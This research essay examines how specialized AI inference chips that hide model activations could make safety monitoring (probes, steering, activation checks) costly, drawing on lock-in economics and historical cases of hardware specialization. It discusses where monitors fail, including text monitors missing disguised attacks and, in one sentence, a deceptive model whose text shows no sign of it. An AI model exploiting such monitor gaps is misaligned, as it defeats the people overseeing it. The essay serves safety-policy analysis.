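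On a GPU, rounding errors can reveal that a company processed undeclared work in the same batch. A deterministic chip whose results don't depend on batch size would remove that evidence. Access to activations also complicates the case for deterministic chips, because it makes verification much more efficient. When Karvonen and colleagues compared compressed activations instead of tokens, they needed only 2 tokens to detect the 4-bit version. But activations alone can't show that the model generated the text, because a company could write an answer itself and run it through the model afterwards.

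Recomputation can confirm which model produced an answer, but not whether the answer is safe. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that hardware checks could also let outside auditors evaluate a model without seeing its weights.

### Is oversight moving from internals to text?

Cheaper inference by itself gives companies little reason to abandon probes. On a chip that exposes the model's activations, a probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, so replacing it with a text monitor wouldn't save money.

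If the chip hides its activations, a probe becomes more expensive than a text monitor. In the earlier example, the main model cost $100 on GPUs and $20 on the cheaper chip. To use a probe, the company would have to replay each conversation through a copy of the model on a GPU. Karvonen and colleagues say a GPU typically processes existing text three to five times as fast as it generates new text, so if most of the $100 paid for generation, the replay would cost roughly $20 to $33. That is at least as much as running the main model on the cheaper chip, where a text monitor would cost $2. The company could replay a tenth of its traffic for $2 to $3.30, but it would then miss most individual attacks.

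There is no published evidence that this shift has begun. Anthropic has moved in the opposite direction, from classifiers that read only text to a system that starts with a probe, and Google has added probes to Gemini. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI uses a fast topic classifier followed by one that uses more compute, but there is no evidence that it chose this design because of its hardware. Anthropic and Google can both read activations on the chips they use, so their choices are weak evidence of what a company would do with a chip that didn't expose them.

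## When does a hardware choice become hard to leave?

When a cheaper chip comes on the market, safety techniques that still need GPUs become expensive by comparison, even if nothing about them has changed. Suppose a workload costs 1 unit on GPUs, and a technique such as steering adds a fraction t to that cost. A specialized chip runs the same workload s times more cheaply, for 1/s, but cannot run the technique. A company that wants the technique has to use GPUs, and pays a premium over the cheapest way of running the model:

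premium = (1 + t) ÷ (1/s) − 1 = s(1 + t) − 1

If a technique adds 5% to the cost of running a service on GPUs, and GPUs are the only option, s is 1 and the premium is 5%. If a specialized chip can run the service for a fifth of the cost, but only without the technique, the premium is 425%. A service that costs $100 on GPUs would cost $105 with the technique, compared with $20 on the specialized chip without it. A company that has already moved to the specialized chip faces the same premium for going back to GPUs to use the technique.

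Nearly all of this premium comes from s. Even if the technique were free to run on GPUs, the premium would fall only from 425% to 400%. Tools like DMI-Lib, which make it much cheaper to read activations on a GPU, therefore do little to keep a company from switching. Changing the specialized chip would help far more. If an access point for activations made that chip 5% more expensive, and the technique added another 5%, the premium would be about 10%.

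### Sending only some traffic to GPUs

The company may need the technique for only some requests. If it sends a fraction f of its traffic to GPUs and runs the rest on the specialized chip, its average cost is (1 − f)/s + f(1 + t), and the premium becomes:

premium = f × (s(1 + t) − 1)

With s = 5 and t = 0.05, sending 1% of traffic to GPUs adds a premium of about 4%. The table shows other cases, all for a technique that adds 5%.

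| Share of traffic sent to GPUs | Chip 2 times cheaper | Chip 5 times cheaper | Chip 20 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 4.3% | 20% |
| 10% | 11% | 43% | 200% |
| 100% | 110% | 425% | 2,000% |

Routing works best when the operator can tell which requests need the technique before the model starts on them. It might route by customer, using GPUs for accounts that work with dangerous pathogens or for agents that can change a client's servers. The operator also needs the same model on both kinds of chip and enough work to keep the GPUs busy. If the GPUs are idle half the time, each routed request costs twice as much and the 4% premium rises to 9.5%. Batches are also small when few requests are routed, and GPUs are cheap only when many users share each reading of the weights.

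Routing fails when the operator needs the technique to find the risky requests. Anthropic's probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, but it has to run on all the traffic to choose which requests to pass on. A text classifier could do the sorting, but any attack it missed would never reach the GPUs. In Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed about a fifth of new attacks disguised as stories. If the model itself is being deceptive, the text may show no sign of it.

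If a conversation becomes risky halfway through and moves to a GPU, the GPU has to process all the earlier text again, unless the two kinds of chip can exchange KV caches, as they do in one of NVIDIA's arrangements. Some flaws also affect every user. A company with enough GPUs for 1% of its traffic would need 100 times as many to steer the model for everyone, and might not find them at short notice.

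### How long does a cheaper chip stay cheaper?

The premium lasts only as long as the specialized chip keeps its lead. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, argue that specialized processors used to be a poor investment because general-purpose ones soon caught up. The performance that a dollar bought in general-purpose processors rose 48% a year from 2000 to 2004, but has risen less than 10% a year since 2008. If general-purpose chips improve by a fraction g each year and the specialized chip does not improve, its lead lasts:

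years of advantage = ln s ÷ ln(1 + g)

A specialized chip's fivefold lead over GPUs lasts about 4 years if GPUs improve by 48% a year, and almost 17 years if they improve by 10%. GPU memory bandwidth rose 17-fold between 2012 and 2022, or about 33% a year. At that rate, GPUs would erase a fivefold lead in decoding in under six years if prices stayed the same. But makers of specialized chips also release new versions, so the lead might not shrink at all.

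The savings also have to cover the cost of developing the chip. If serving a model on GPUs would cost G, and the specialized chip has a fixed cost of F, specializing pays when:

G × (1 − 1/s) > F

Liu and colleagues estimate that each new set of weights for their hardwired design would cost $44.3 million. With s = 5, the chips would have to replace at least $55 million of GPU spending to recover that cost before the company wanted new weights. Serving a popular chatbot could easily require that much GPU spending, but serving a weight-sparse model to a few hundred researchers could not, even though hardwired circuits might suit that model unusually well.

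Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to split into a "fast lane" of applications with their own chips and a "slow lane" of applications left on general-purpose ones. As customers leave, there is less money to improve the general-purpose chips, which gives the remaining customers more reason to leave. Safety techniques that work only on GPUs could end up in the slow lane. GPUs seem less likely to decline this way than ordinary processors were, because AI companies still need chips that can train models, and their purchases fund new GPUs even if inference moves to other chips.

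### How a market tips

So far, each company's choice has depended only on its own costs. The economist W. Brian Arthur studied what happens when each buyer's choice also makes the same choice more attractive to the next buyer. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, developed a model from an earlier working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). It has two technologies, A and B, and two equally common kinds of buyer. R-buyers naturally prefer A and S-buyers prefer B. They arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks the technology with the higher payoff:

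payoff = the buyer's own value for the technology + k × number of earlier adopters

Here k is how much each earlier adopter adds, for example by paying for improvements. (Arthur lets it differ between the two kinds of buyer.) An S-buyer gives up B and chooses A once:

A's lead in adopters > (S-buyer's value for B − S-buyer's value for A) ÷ k

Suppose A is the GPU and B is a specialized chip that does not expose its activations. S-buyers, who just want cheap tokens, value the specialized chip at 10 units more than a GPU, and each adopter of a chip adds half a unit to its value. Once GPUs are more than 20 adopters ahead, S-buyers also choose GPUs. Every later purchase then widens the lead, so the market is locked in to GPUs. It can lock in to the specialized chip in the same way if B gets far enough ahead.

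Until one technology reaches its threshold, the lead moves up or down by one with each buyer, like a running count of coin tosses. The lead is certain to reach one of the thresholds eventually, but which one depends on chance. If A needs a lead of 20 to win and B needs a lead of 60, A wins 75% of the time from an even start. The winner may not be the technology that would have served buyers better in the long run.

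This result depends on increasing returns. Arthur shows that the two technologies end up with equal shares if each becomes less attractive as more people adopt it. They can also share the market if the gains from adoption eventually level off. A small subsidy can change the outcome before the market tips but has no effect afterwards.

In AI hardware, increasing returns currently favor GPUs, which are flexible chips. GPUs bring in about 80% of accelerator revenue, and many tools for reading and editing activations, including DMI-Lib, depend on NVIDIA's software. A buyer who leaves GPUs gives up that software and the tools that depend on it, so lock-in could protect safety techniques for a while.

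The accelerator market also differs from Arthur's model in ways that make complete lock-in less likely. Arthur assumes many buyers who cannot wait and technologies that nobody owns, whereas a few very large companies buy most AI chips. These companies can plan ahead, negotiate over features and use several kinds of chip at once, as Anthropic already does by running Claude on three. Software that runs the same PyTorch program on different chips also reduces k, because a buyer gains less from choosing what everyone else chose.

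### What the QWERTY keyboard does and does not prove

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming. By the 1890s, engineers had other ways to prevent jams. Some rival machines also had ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words on the home row, where the typist's fingers rest, but manufacturers still standardized on QWERTY.

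David gives three reasons for this. Typists' skills had to match the machine's layout, so a QWERTY typewriter was worth more if many typists knew QWERTY. The whole system became cheaper as more people used it. And typists could not easily recover the time they had spent learning. Makers of other typewriters switched to QWERTY because they could change layouts more cheaply than typists could retrain.

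With AI chips, the hardware is harder to change than the software. A company can rewrite its monitoring software in weeks, but a new chip takes far longer and costs millions of dollars. David's reasoning therefore suggests that safety practice would adapt to the chips. If a company couldn't read a model's activations on its chips, it would probably switch to monitors that read text, and its staff would then build tools and gain experience that apply only to text.

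David also argued that QWERTY was the wrong standard, citing US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed the record and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Their finding doesn't refute David's explanation of how a standard persists, but it makes the keyboard a poor example of a market stuck with a bad one.

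In a later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis separate three claims that people often treat as one when they say a past choice still controls the present.

| Degree of path dependence | What it claims | What it would mean for chips |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts, but does no harm | Companies buy chips that hide activations, and text monitors turn out to work just as well |
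| Second | The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known | Someone invents an essential technique after the chips are in use |
| Third | The choice is bad, and people knew enough to make a better one that was feasible | Buyers could see that access to activations was worth its cost, but ended up without it |

Only the third is a mistake that someone could have avoided. Losing probes could plausibly qualify, because Anthropic and Google have already published evidence that probes catch attacks with little computation. The case is weaker for steering, since no major lab appears to be using it in production. If chips shut out test-time training and it later proved vital for safety, that would probably be a second-degree case, because there is little direct evidence today that it makes models safer.

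To show a third-degree failure, a critic would need evidence that the loss was real and that companies could not make up for it with text monitors or by replaying conversations on GPUs. The critic would also have to show that the expected harm exceeded the savings, given what people knew when they chose the chip, and that there was a workable way to get the better result. Liebowitz and Margolis include the cost of getting everyone to agree, so if that cost more than the agreement was worth, the outcome was not a mistake.

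They also doubt that such failures are common, because somebody can usually profit by preventing them. The owner of a better technology can subsidize its first users and recover the money from later ones. A head start does not guarantee victory, either. Sony's Betamax had almost the entire American home video market for nearly two years, but VHS, which could record for longer, outsold it within months.

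A chipmaker could likewise design in access to activations and charge for it. But it can charge only for benefits that its customers care about. If a probe stops someone from making a biological weapon, most of the people it protects are not customers of the chipmaker or the AI company. The gap between who pays and who benefits is much larger here than it was for keyboards, where the typist or the employer got most of the benefit of faster typing. Each company could have sound business reasons for choosing the cheapest chip, and the result could still be a third-degree failure, because the definition counts benefits to everyone.

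### The hardware lottery

Hardware can also influence which techniques researchers develop at all. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than the alternatives. Its main example is deep learning. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms decades before neural networks became popular, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications involved. GPUs, developed for graphics, happened to be good at them.

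Winning ideas can then make it harder for others to compete. Hooker estimates that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, and notes that it makes economic sense only if it stays in use for more than three years. Designers therefore build for models that already have paying customers. Capsule networks, an experimental design for recognizing images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs, because they needed operations that those chips did not handle efficiently.

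Weight-sparse transformers have a similar problem. Hooker predicted in 2020 that chips would soon support models with scattered zeros in their weights. Five years later, Gao and colleagues found that skipping the zeros saved time on a GPU only in extremely sparse models.

Probes and steering are much easier to support, because even very specialized chips can already do nearly all the arithmetic these techniques need. A manufacturer may need to change the chip to provide access to the model's activations, but it doesn't need to design a new kind of processor.

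A shared hardware platform has advantages too. On the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, Amir Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg of Google DeepMind describe the argument that when everyone uses similar chips, ideas compete on more equal terms and each improvement helps everybody. They still favor adding programmability to today's successful designs, and suggest judging hardware too specialized if it cannot adapt to new approaches as they appear. In *Beyond Moore's Law*, Yazdanbakhsh (2025) adds that AI models now change every few months, while designers used to plan hardware around workloads that stayed stable for years.

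The post's example of a good compromise is YouTube's video chip, which uses fixed circuits only for the parts of the job that take a lot of computation and rarely change. By the same rule, a chip could have its main weights hardwired as long as its probe weights and steering vectors, which are likely to change, stayed writable.

The hardware lottery would affect safety research most if researchers stopped working on techniques that no company could deploy. They can still test probes and steering on GPUs, but a lab has less reason to fund that work if it can't use the results on any of its production chips.

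### Paying for flexibility before anyone knows what it is for

A company choosing a chip today does not know which safety techniques it will need during the chip's life. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed this kind of decision in a 1974 paper on whether to develop wild land. Development is hard to undo, while waiting leaves both choices open. If people expect to learn more about what the land is worth, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which economists call option value. This is true even for someone who does not mind risk.

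Suppose a company can rent chips without access to activations for $20 million a year, or chips with access for $21 million. After the first year, it learns whether it needs a certain technique on all its traffic in the second year. The technique adds 5% to the cost of running the model. With the technique, running the model on GPUs would cost $105 million a year.

| Choice in the first year | Two-year cost if the technique is not needed | Two-year cost if it is needed |
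|---|---|---|
| Chips without access | $40 million | $125 million |
| Chips with access | $42 million | $43 million |
| GPUs | $200 million | $205 million |

The chips with access cost $2 million more if the company never needs the technique and save about $82 million if it does, so they are cheaper on average if the chance of needing it is above about 2.4%. One access point can also support several techniques. If four techniques each had an independent 1% chance of becoming necessary, none would justify the extra cost alone, but together they would, because the chance of needing at least one is 3.9%.

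The same calculation does not justify staying on GPUs just in case. Even if the company were certain to need the technique in the second year, it would do better to use the cheap chips for the first year and then switch. Option value is a poor reason to give up a fivefold saving, but a good reason to add inexpensive flexibility, such as an access point or a small amount of writable memory.

These figures depend on untested assumptions. No manufacturer has published the cost of adding an access point to an inference chip, and 5% is only an illustration. The option is worthless if the company doesn't learn that it needs the technique until after it has replaced the chips, or if the access point doesn't support the technique.

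### Who pays, and who benefits?

The example assumes that the company would pay $105 million for the technique if it had to. But it might decide to do without the technique, in which case the value of flexibility to the company depends on how much of the resulting harm it would have to bear.

Providing access takes engineering time and space on the chip, and the chipmaker passes the cost on to AI companies and their users. They also get some of the benefits. An AI company may have fewer embarrassing incidents, and it can use activations to speed up its models through speculative decoding. The rest of the benefit goes to the public. Suppose access costs a company $2 million and is worth $1 million to it and $10 million to everyone else. The company will turn it down, even though society as a whole would gain $9 million.

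This problem is smaller when one company makes the chips, runs the models and is responsible for their safety. Google designs TPUs and uses probes on Gemini, so the team that wants access works at the same company as the team that can provide it. A startup such as Etched has to guess what its customers will pay for. Large customers could help by asking for access before the design is final, when it is cheapest to add.

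Competition makes it harder for a company to act alone. A company could probably keep its customers while paying a 4% premium to route some requests to GPUs, but not while paying 425% to run everything there. Legal liability for harm would give companies more reason to pay for access. A rule requiring access on every chip that serves powerful models would go further, because no company could then undercut its rivals by leaving access out.

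## What happened when earlier technologies specialized?

When earlier technologies specialized, as AI chips are doing now, designs that suited most users left a minority worse off. Some of these minorities recovered within a few years, some found a partial substitute for what they had lost, and some never recovered.

### Capsule networks

An ordinary artificial neuron outputs one number. Each unit in a capsule network, one of Hooker's examples of an idea poorly suited to the hardware, outputs a small group of numbers that can describe an object's position and angle in an image as well as its presence. In one common version, the group is a 4 by 4 matrix, so the network has to multiply many tiny matrices. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* describes the main operation as these multiplications plus an extra step to combine the results.

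AI accelerators are much better at multiplying large matrices than small ones. For example, a chip with a 128 by 128 grid of multipliers can hold 32 separate 4 by 4 matrices along the grid's diagonal, but these use only 512 of its 16,384 multipliers, or about 3%.

Barham and Isard (2019), in *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, describe what went wrong when they worked on capsules for GPUs and TPUs. Much of the trouble was in the software. Engineers hand-tune a short list of popular operations for each chip, and a compiler has to generate code for everything else. To test such compilers, Barham and Isard tried an ordinary image convolution, which should have been easier than capsules. After the compiler had searched for an hour, its code was still 8 times too slow. In another test, a compiler needed about 17 minutes to beat one hand-written routine, and a complete network contains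 many.

The fastest option was to rearrange the capsule calculation into operations already supported. That meant copying about 100 times as much data as the calculation needed, on chips where moving data is often the main limit on speed.

Barham and Isard argue that this problem reinforces itself, because engineers keep improving the speed of five-year-old benchmarks while new ideas get harder to try. *How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* (2021) later presented two software speedups, but capsules never came into wide use. Hardware was probably not the only reason, since capsule networks also struggled with large, complicated images, and transformers soon drew attention away from them. The case shows that poor hardware support can slow research on an idea, but not that capsule networks would have succeeded with better support.

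### Google's first TPU

Google began work on its first TPU in late 2013. The chip did only inference, and its main grid multiplied 8-bit integers. That format was attractive because an 8-bit integer multiplication can use a sixth of the energy and a sixth of the chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one (Jouppi, 2017). In a talk, *ML*, one of the chip's lead designers said the TPU delivered more than 10 times as much performance per dollar as the alternatives, counting the cost of power over its lifetime (Jouppi, 2024).

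Jouppi proposed specializing the chip further with a hardwired unit for convolutions, the operation behind image recognition at the time. The team dropped the idea within a day because researchers kept changing the size of their convolutions. Within a couple of years, image recognition was only a small part of the chip's work. Jouppi concludes that giving up the last 10–20% of optimization was better than having a chip that was obsolete after a year.

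Even so, the restrictions that remained caused problems. In late 2014, while the factory was making the first TPU, the team realized that training limited Google's production of new models, and the chip could not train models. Some models also lost too much accuracy at 8 bits. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021), a retrospective by Jouppi and colleagues, gives the example of segmentation, in which a model labels each part of an image. Developers had originally told the chip's designers they could accept a 1% loss of quality, but as models improved, 1% became a lot to give up. Jouppi adds that subtle quantization problems once delayed a model's release by months.

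Google's second TPU, deployed in 2017, added most of what the first one lacked. It could train models, and it used bfloat16, a number format that covers the same range as the usual 32-bit format. It also had more general circuits for work other than matrix multiplication. In early 2015, while Google was designing the chip, researchers introduced batch normalization, a method that rescales activations and made training up to 14 times faster. The team enlarged the chip's vector unit and added an inverse square root operation to support it. If the method had appeared a few months later, these changes might have had to wait for another chip.

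When Google returned to inference-only chips with the TPUv4i, it kept floating-point arithmetic alongside 8-bit integers. It also kept the same compiler for training and inference, so that a model that trained well would behave much the same way in use.

This recovery was unusually easy because the people who needed the missing features worked for the company that designed the chip, and training better models was in everyone's interest. Google still had to build a new chip, since no update could add floating-point multipliers to the old one.

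### Mining chips

Bitcoin miners compete to find a number that, when combined with other data and run twice through a function called SHA-256, produces a small enough output. Each attempt is called a hash. The function has not changed since Bitcoin began in 2009, so it is well suited to a chip that computes nothing else.

*The Evolution of Bitcoin Hardware* (Taylor, 2017) describes how Bitcoin miners moved from ordinary processors to GPUs in 2010, to reconfigurable chips (FPGAs) in 2011, and to custom mining chips in January 2013. The table is calculated from Taylor's prices and power figures.

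| Machine | Hashes per second | Per dollar of purchase price | Per joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD 7970 GPU | 675 million | 1.5 million | 3.4 million |
| Board with four FPGAs | 860 million | 0.8 million | 22 million |
| Antminer S9, a custom machine with 189 chips | 13.5 trillion | 6.4 billion | 10 billion |

The custom machine computed about 3,000 times as many hashes per joule as the GPU. Bitcoin's rules raise the difficulty as total mining power grows, so the new machines made the old ones unprofitable to run. FPGAs had been competitive for less than two years. Newer custom machines then made earlier ones unprofitable too. Taylor calculates that, at the average rate at which difficulty had grown, a machine earned 57% of its lifetime income in its first three months.

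People who had mined on GPUs never got back into Bitcoin, but they could sell their GPUs to gamers. The owner of an old custom machine could sell it only to a miner with cheaper electricity. That is still true. Core Scientific, a large American mining company, will leave Bitcoin mining by the end of December 2026, and another, CleanSpark, has signed a $6.6 billion AI lease, according to PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026). Such companies can reuse their sites and power connections for AI, but not their mining chips, which cannot run a neural network.

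Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, offers a better comparison between flexible and specialized chips because miners used both, and both lost this market on the same day. Most miners used GPUs because Ethereum's designers had chosen a memory-intensive mining function to limit the advantage of custom chips. Ethereum stopped using mining on September 15, 2022, in a change called the Merge.

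Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues (2023) tracked where Ethereum's mining power went after the Merge in *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge*. At the peak, at least 41% of it had moved to other currencies. Five months later, at least 12% was still mining them, although mining paid 87.7% less than it had on Ethereum. Mark D'Aria, who ran a used-GPU business, had warned in The Block's *What's left for Ethereum GPU miners after the merge* that Ethereum provided about 95% of GPU miners' income and that the other coins were too small to support everyone who moved.

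GPU owners could choose among coins with quite different mining functions, but owners of Ethereum's custom machines could mine only offshoots of Ethereum, chiefly Ethereum Classic. Total mining power on Ethereum Classic rose from about 50 to 308 trillion hashes per second in eight days. If the coin's price and rewards had stayed the same, each machine already mining it would have earned about a sixth as much as before.

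GPUs also had uses outside mining. Two mining companies, Hut 8 and HIVE, moved some of theirs to AI and scientific computing, though Kiffer and colleagues note that both reported major losses. The scale was modest at first, with Hut 8 planning to move 180 GPUs, according to Blockworks' *Miners Hive Blockchain Technologies, Hut 8 Prep for Ethereum Merge*. Demand from AI later more than offset the harm that analysts had expected GPU makers to suffer when Ethereum mining ended. Flexibility helped, but partly by luck, since few miners had bought GPUs with language models in mind.

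A hardwired AI chip, like a Bitcoin mining chip, can't switch to a different computation. This limitation is harder to justify for AI, because Bitcoin has always used SHA-256, while a language model can become outdated within months.

### Double-precision arithmetic

Scientists who simulate the climate, molecules or airflow over a wing often need 64-bit numbers, known as double precision, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. AI needs far less precision, so chipmakers have been giving space once used for 64-bit circuits to other circuits. NVIDIA's published peak speeds show how quickly this happened.

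| NVIDIA GPU | Double-precision matrix operations per second |
|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 67 trillion |
| B200 (2024) | 37 trillion |
| B300 (2025) | Just over 1 trillion |
| Rubin (2026) | 33 trillion in hardware; 200 trillion with emulation |

Many scientific programs are limited more by memory speed than by arithmetic, so cutting double-precision capacity slows them less. But the B300 has so little that it may slow even these programs. A typical sparse-matrix calculation reads 12 bytes for every two operations. The chip's memory supplies 8 terabytes per second, enough for about 1.3 trillion operations per second, which is roughly the most its double-precision circuits can do.

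Emulation, the figure in the last row, builds accurate results out of low-precision arithmetic. The best-known method is the Ozaki scheme, named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki. In its simplest form, software cuts each matrix into slices, each holding the next few binary digits of every number:

A = A₁ + 2⁻⁷A₂ + 2⁻¹⁴A₃ + …

Eight slices of 7 bits cover the 53 significant bits of a double-precision number. Multiplying A by B then means multiplying every slice of A by every slice of B, for 64 products. The software can skip 28 of them because they affect only digits beyond the final precision. The chip computes the other 36 with 8-bit integers and adds them up exactly.

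Replacing one multiplication with 36 can still save time, because the 8-bit circuits can be more than 36 times as fast. Ozaki, Uchino and Imamura (2025), in *Ozaki Scheme II*, cut the number to roughly 15 by multiplying remainders instead of slices. On NVIDIA's GH200, a chip of the H100's generation, they measured 57 to 80 trillion operations per second, faster than the chip's own double-precision circuits. On the RTX 4090, a gaming GPU whose double-precision hardware peaks at about 1.3 trillion, they reached 7 to 10 trillion.

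The scientists have recovered a good deal, but only for large matrix multiplications. Emulation helps little with programs that mostly add vectors or process sparse matrices. It also needs more slices, and therefore more time, when a row contains both very large and very small numbers.

The workaround also depends on circuits that chipmakers include for other customers. The usual version of the Ozaki scheme relied on 8-bit integer arithmetic, which the B300 also cut sharply because AI developers were moving to 8-bit and 4-bit floating point. Mukunoki (2025), in *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic*, adapted the scheme to 8-bit floating point instead.

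Government spending on scientific supercomputers has also helped. AMD has designed a separate version of its accelerator for this market, the MI430X, which keeps fast double precision in hardware.

### Light-water reactors

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry away heat and, in most designs, a moderator to slow neutrons. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. Engineers in the 1950s could choose from several other combinations, including heavy water and a graphite core cooled by gas. More than 80% of the world's power reactors now use light water.

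Robin Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in*, explains the dominance of light water reactors with Arthur's theory of increasing returns. The US Navy funded light water because it wanted a compact reactor for submarines, and the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. When the American government wanted a civilian power station, light water was the most developed design, and the Shippingport station opened in 1957 with a reactor from the Navy's programme. In the 1960s, General Electric and Westinghouse sold complete plants at fixed prices, often at a loss, to build up the market. By the time other designs were ready, light water had years of operating experience.

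The developers of other reactors lost out, and the public may have too. Supporters of gas-cooled reactors argued that their design was safer because its large mass of graphite heats up slowly if the cooling fails, which gives operators more time to respond.

Nobody can say how much was lost by settling on light water, because no other design has had comparable investment and experience. Cowan reports that many considered light water inferior. The evidence from the alternatives that countries built is mixed. Canada's heavy-water reactors have worked well and sold abroad. Britain's second generation of gas-cooled reactors ran years late and far over budget, and Fort St. Vrain, an American gas-cooled reactor, was so unreliable that its owner closed it in 1989.

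Heavy-water reactors survived with steady government support. Helium cooling is only now getting another serious trial. China began commercial operation of a small helium-cooled plant in December 2023, 68 years after the *Nautilus* sailed.

This is the only one of these cases in which safety was at stake. The Navy's choice was reasonable for submarines. A series of purchases that each made sense at the time led the civilian industry away from reactors with slower-heating cores, without anyone having to decide that it should abandon them.

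### Graphics chips

Graphics chips, by contrast, became less specialized over time. In the 1990s, a consumer graphics chip offered a fixed set of operations for placing triangles on a screen, lighting them and covering them with textures. If a game developer wanted an effect outside that set, the main processor had to produce it, usually much too slowly.

Chipmakers made graphics chips programmable in stages. NVIDIA's GeForce 3, released in 2001, let developers write short programs to control how the chip handled each corner of a triangle. In 2006, the GeForce 8800 replaced the separate units for corners and pixels with a single pool of programmable processors. The shared pool was also more efficient, because its processors could do whichever kind of work a scene required. With separate units, a scene made of a few large triangles overloaded the pixel units while the corner units sat idle.

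Scientists benefited from graphics chips (GPUs) without having paid for their development. In the early 2000s, a few ran calculations on GPUs by encoding the numbers as textures and the arithmetic as drawing operations. NVIDIA made this unnecessary in 2007 with CUDA, its system for general-purpose programming on GPUs. In 2012, researchers used two gaming GPUs to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that brought deep learning to wide attention.

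The reversal was never complete. Graphics chips still use fixed circuits for steps that rarely change, such as working out which pixels a triangle covers, and NVIDIA has added new ones, including the matrix multipliers that now perform most of the computation in AI. Myer and Sutherland described this cycle between specialized and general hardware in 1968, in *On the Design of Display Processors*. They kept adding features to a simple graphics processor until it became a general computer. It then made sense to add another simple graphics processor.

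### What helped the losers recover?

A minority of users could plausibly get back a feature that a specialized design took away if they have the money to buy a different design, if they find a software workaround, or if the majority wants the feature too.

| Who lost out | Money | Software workaround | Shared interest with the majority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule researchers | Little | Slow | No | Never recovered |
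| Google teams that needed training or floating point | Yes | Partial | Yes | Recovered in the next generation |
| GPU miners on Bitcoin | Not enough to matter | No | No | Never recovered |
| Owners of Ethereum mining chips | No | Move to a similar coin | No | Lost most of their income |
| Scientists who need double precision | Yes, from governments | Good for matrix multiplication | In part | Partly recovered |
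| Developers of other reactors | In some countries | None possible | No | Survived in niches |
| Scientists using graphics chips | Little | Awkward | Yes | Gained more than they had asked for |

Users did best when they shared a strong interest with the majority. In both such cases they got nearly everything they wanted, and the scientists who used graphics chips spent hardly any of their own money. Money without a shared interest sustained an alternative, as with heavy-water reactors, but did not change the main design. Workarounds ranged from useless to excellent. The best one, emulation, let scientists use circuits that AI companies were paying for, so it also depended on what the majority wanted.

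The same three conditions can be checked for the safety techniques that specialized inference chips might restrict.

| Technique | Money | Workaround if the chip doesn't support it | Who else wants the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Yes: Anthropic and Google both use them | Replay the text on a GPU | Developers of speculative decoding |
| Steering | Unclear, with no major lab known to use it in production | Adapters, for some kinds of steering | Customers who want to customize a model |
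| Test-time training | Yes, mainly for reasons other than safety | Train an adapter on a GPU | Anyone who wants models with longer memories |
| Recurrent models | Yes | Use programmable chips | Developers of hybrid models already on the market |
| Weight-sparse models | Little | Study them on GPUs | Almost nobody |

Weight-sparse models are in much the same position as capsule networks, but they also need far more computation than dense models of similar ability. Recurrent models are in nearly the opposite position, since Etched changed its pitch to include them without any pressure from safety researchers.

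Probes meet all three conditions, but the interest they share with speculative decoding could be narrower than it looks. Speculative decoding only needs activations to reach the small drafting model. If both models run on the same chip, the designer can connect them internally without providing a way for activations to leave the chip. Customers would then get the speed they wanted, but nobody could get the activations needed to run a probe. Even a usable connection could disappear in a later generation if developers found a drafting method that didn't need activations, just as the B300 dropped the integer arithmetic that emulation used. An operator who relies on a feature meant for somebody else should therefore ask the supplier to document it and commit to keeping it.

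The loss of a safety technique can also go unnoticed, unlike the other losses from specialization. A climate scientist notices at once when a simulation runs 30 times slower, and a miner notices when the income stops. But a company that gives up probes may notice nothing, because the attacks that its remaining monitors miss don't appear in its records. User complaints did a lot to bring floating point back to Google's inference chips, but users may not complain about a missing probe until something goes wrong.

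### How far do the comparisons hold?

Most of these cases concern arithmetic that became slow. Probes and steering need hardly any arithmetic, but they do need the chip to provide access to the model's activations. Lack of access is easier to prevent than any of the other problems, but potentially harder to work around on the chip itself. A scientist can combine 36 rough multiplications into one accurate one, but an operator can't reconstruct activations from a few sentences of output and needs a copy of the model on other hardware.

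The timescales also differ, since power stations run for decades. Jouppi allows at least a year to design an AI chip, another to deploy it, and six or more in service, so a mistake in AI hardware should not last as long as one in reactors. But eight years is a long time in AI, and a safety failure could do damage well before the chips wear out.

The three conditions also come from the same seven groups that appear to confirm them. A shared interest is easy to see once a feature has come back. Before 2001, a scientist might not have guessed that video games would lead chipmakers to build programmable processors.

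These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember specialization when it makes a good story. Designers constantly remove features that nobody misses. The first TPU had no caches or branch predictors, the circuits that an ordinary processor uses to guess which data and instructions it will need next, and Google's next two generations of TPU had no caches either. Hardly anyone cites this as a case of lock-in, because no one was harmed. A fair sample would include hundreds of such decisions, and would probably make specialization look safer than these cases do.

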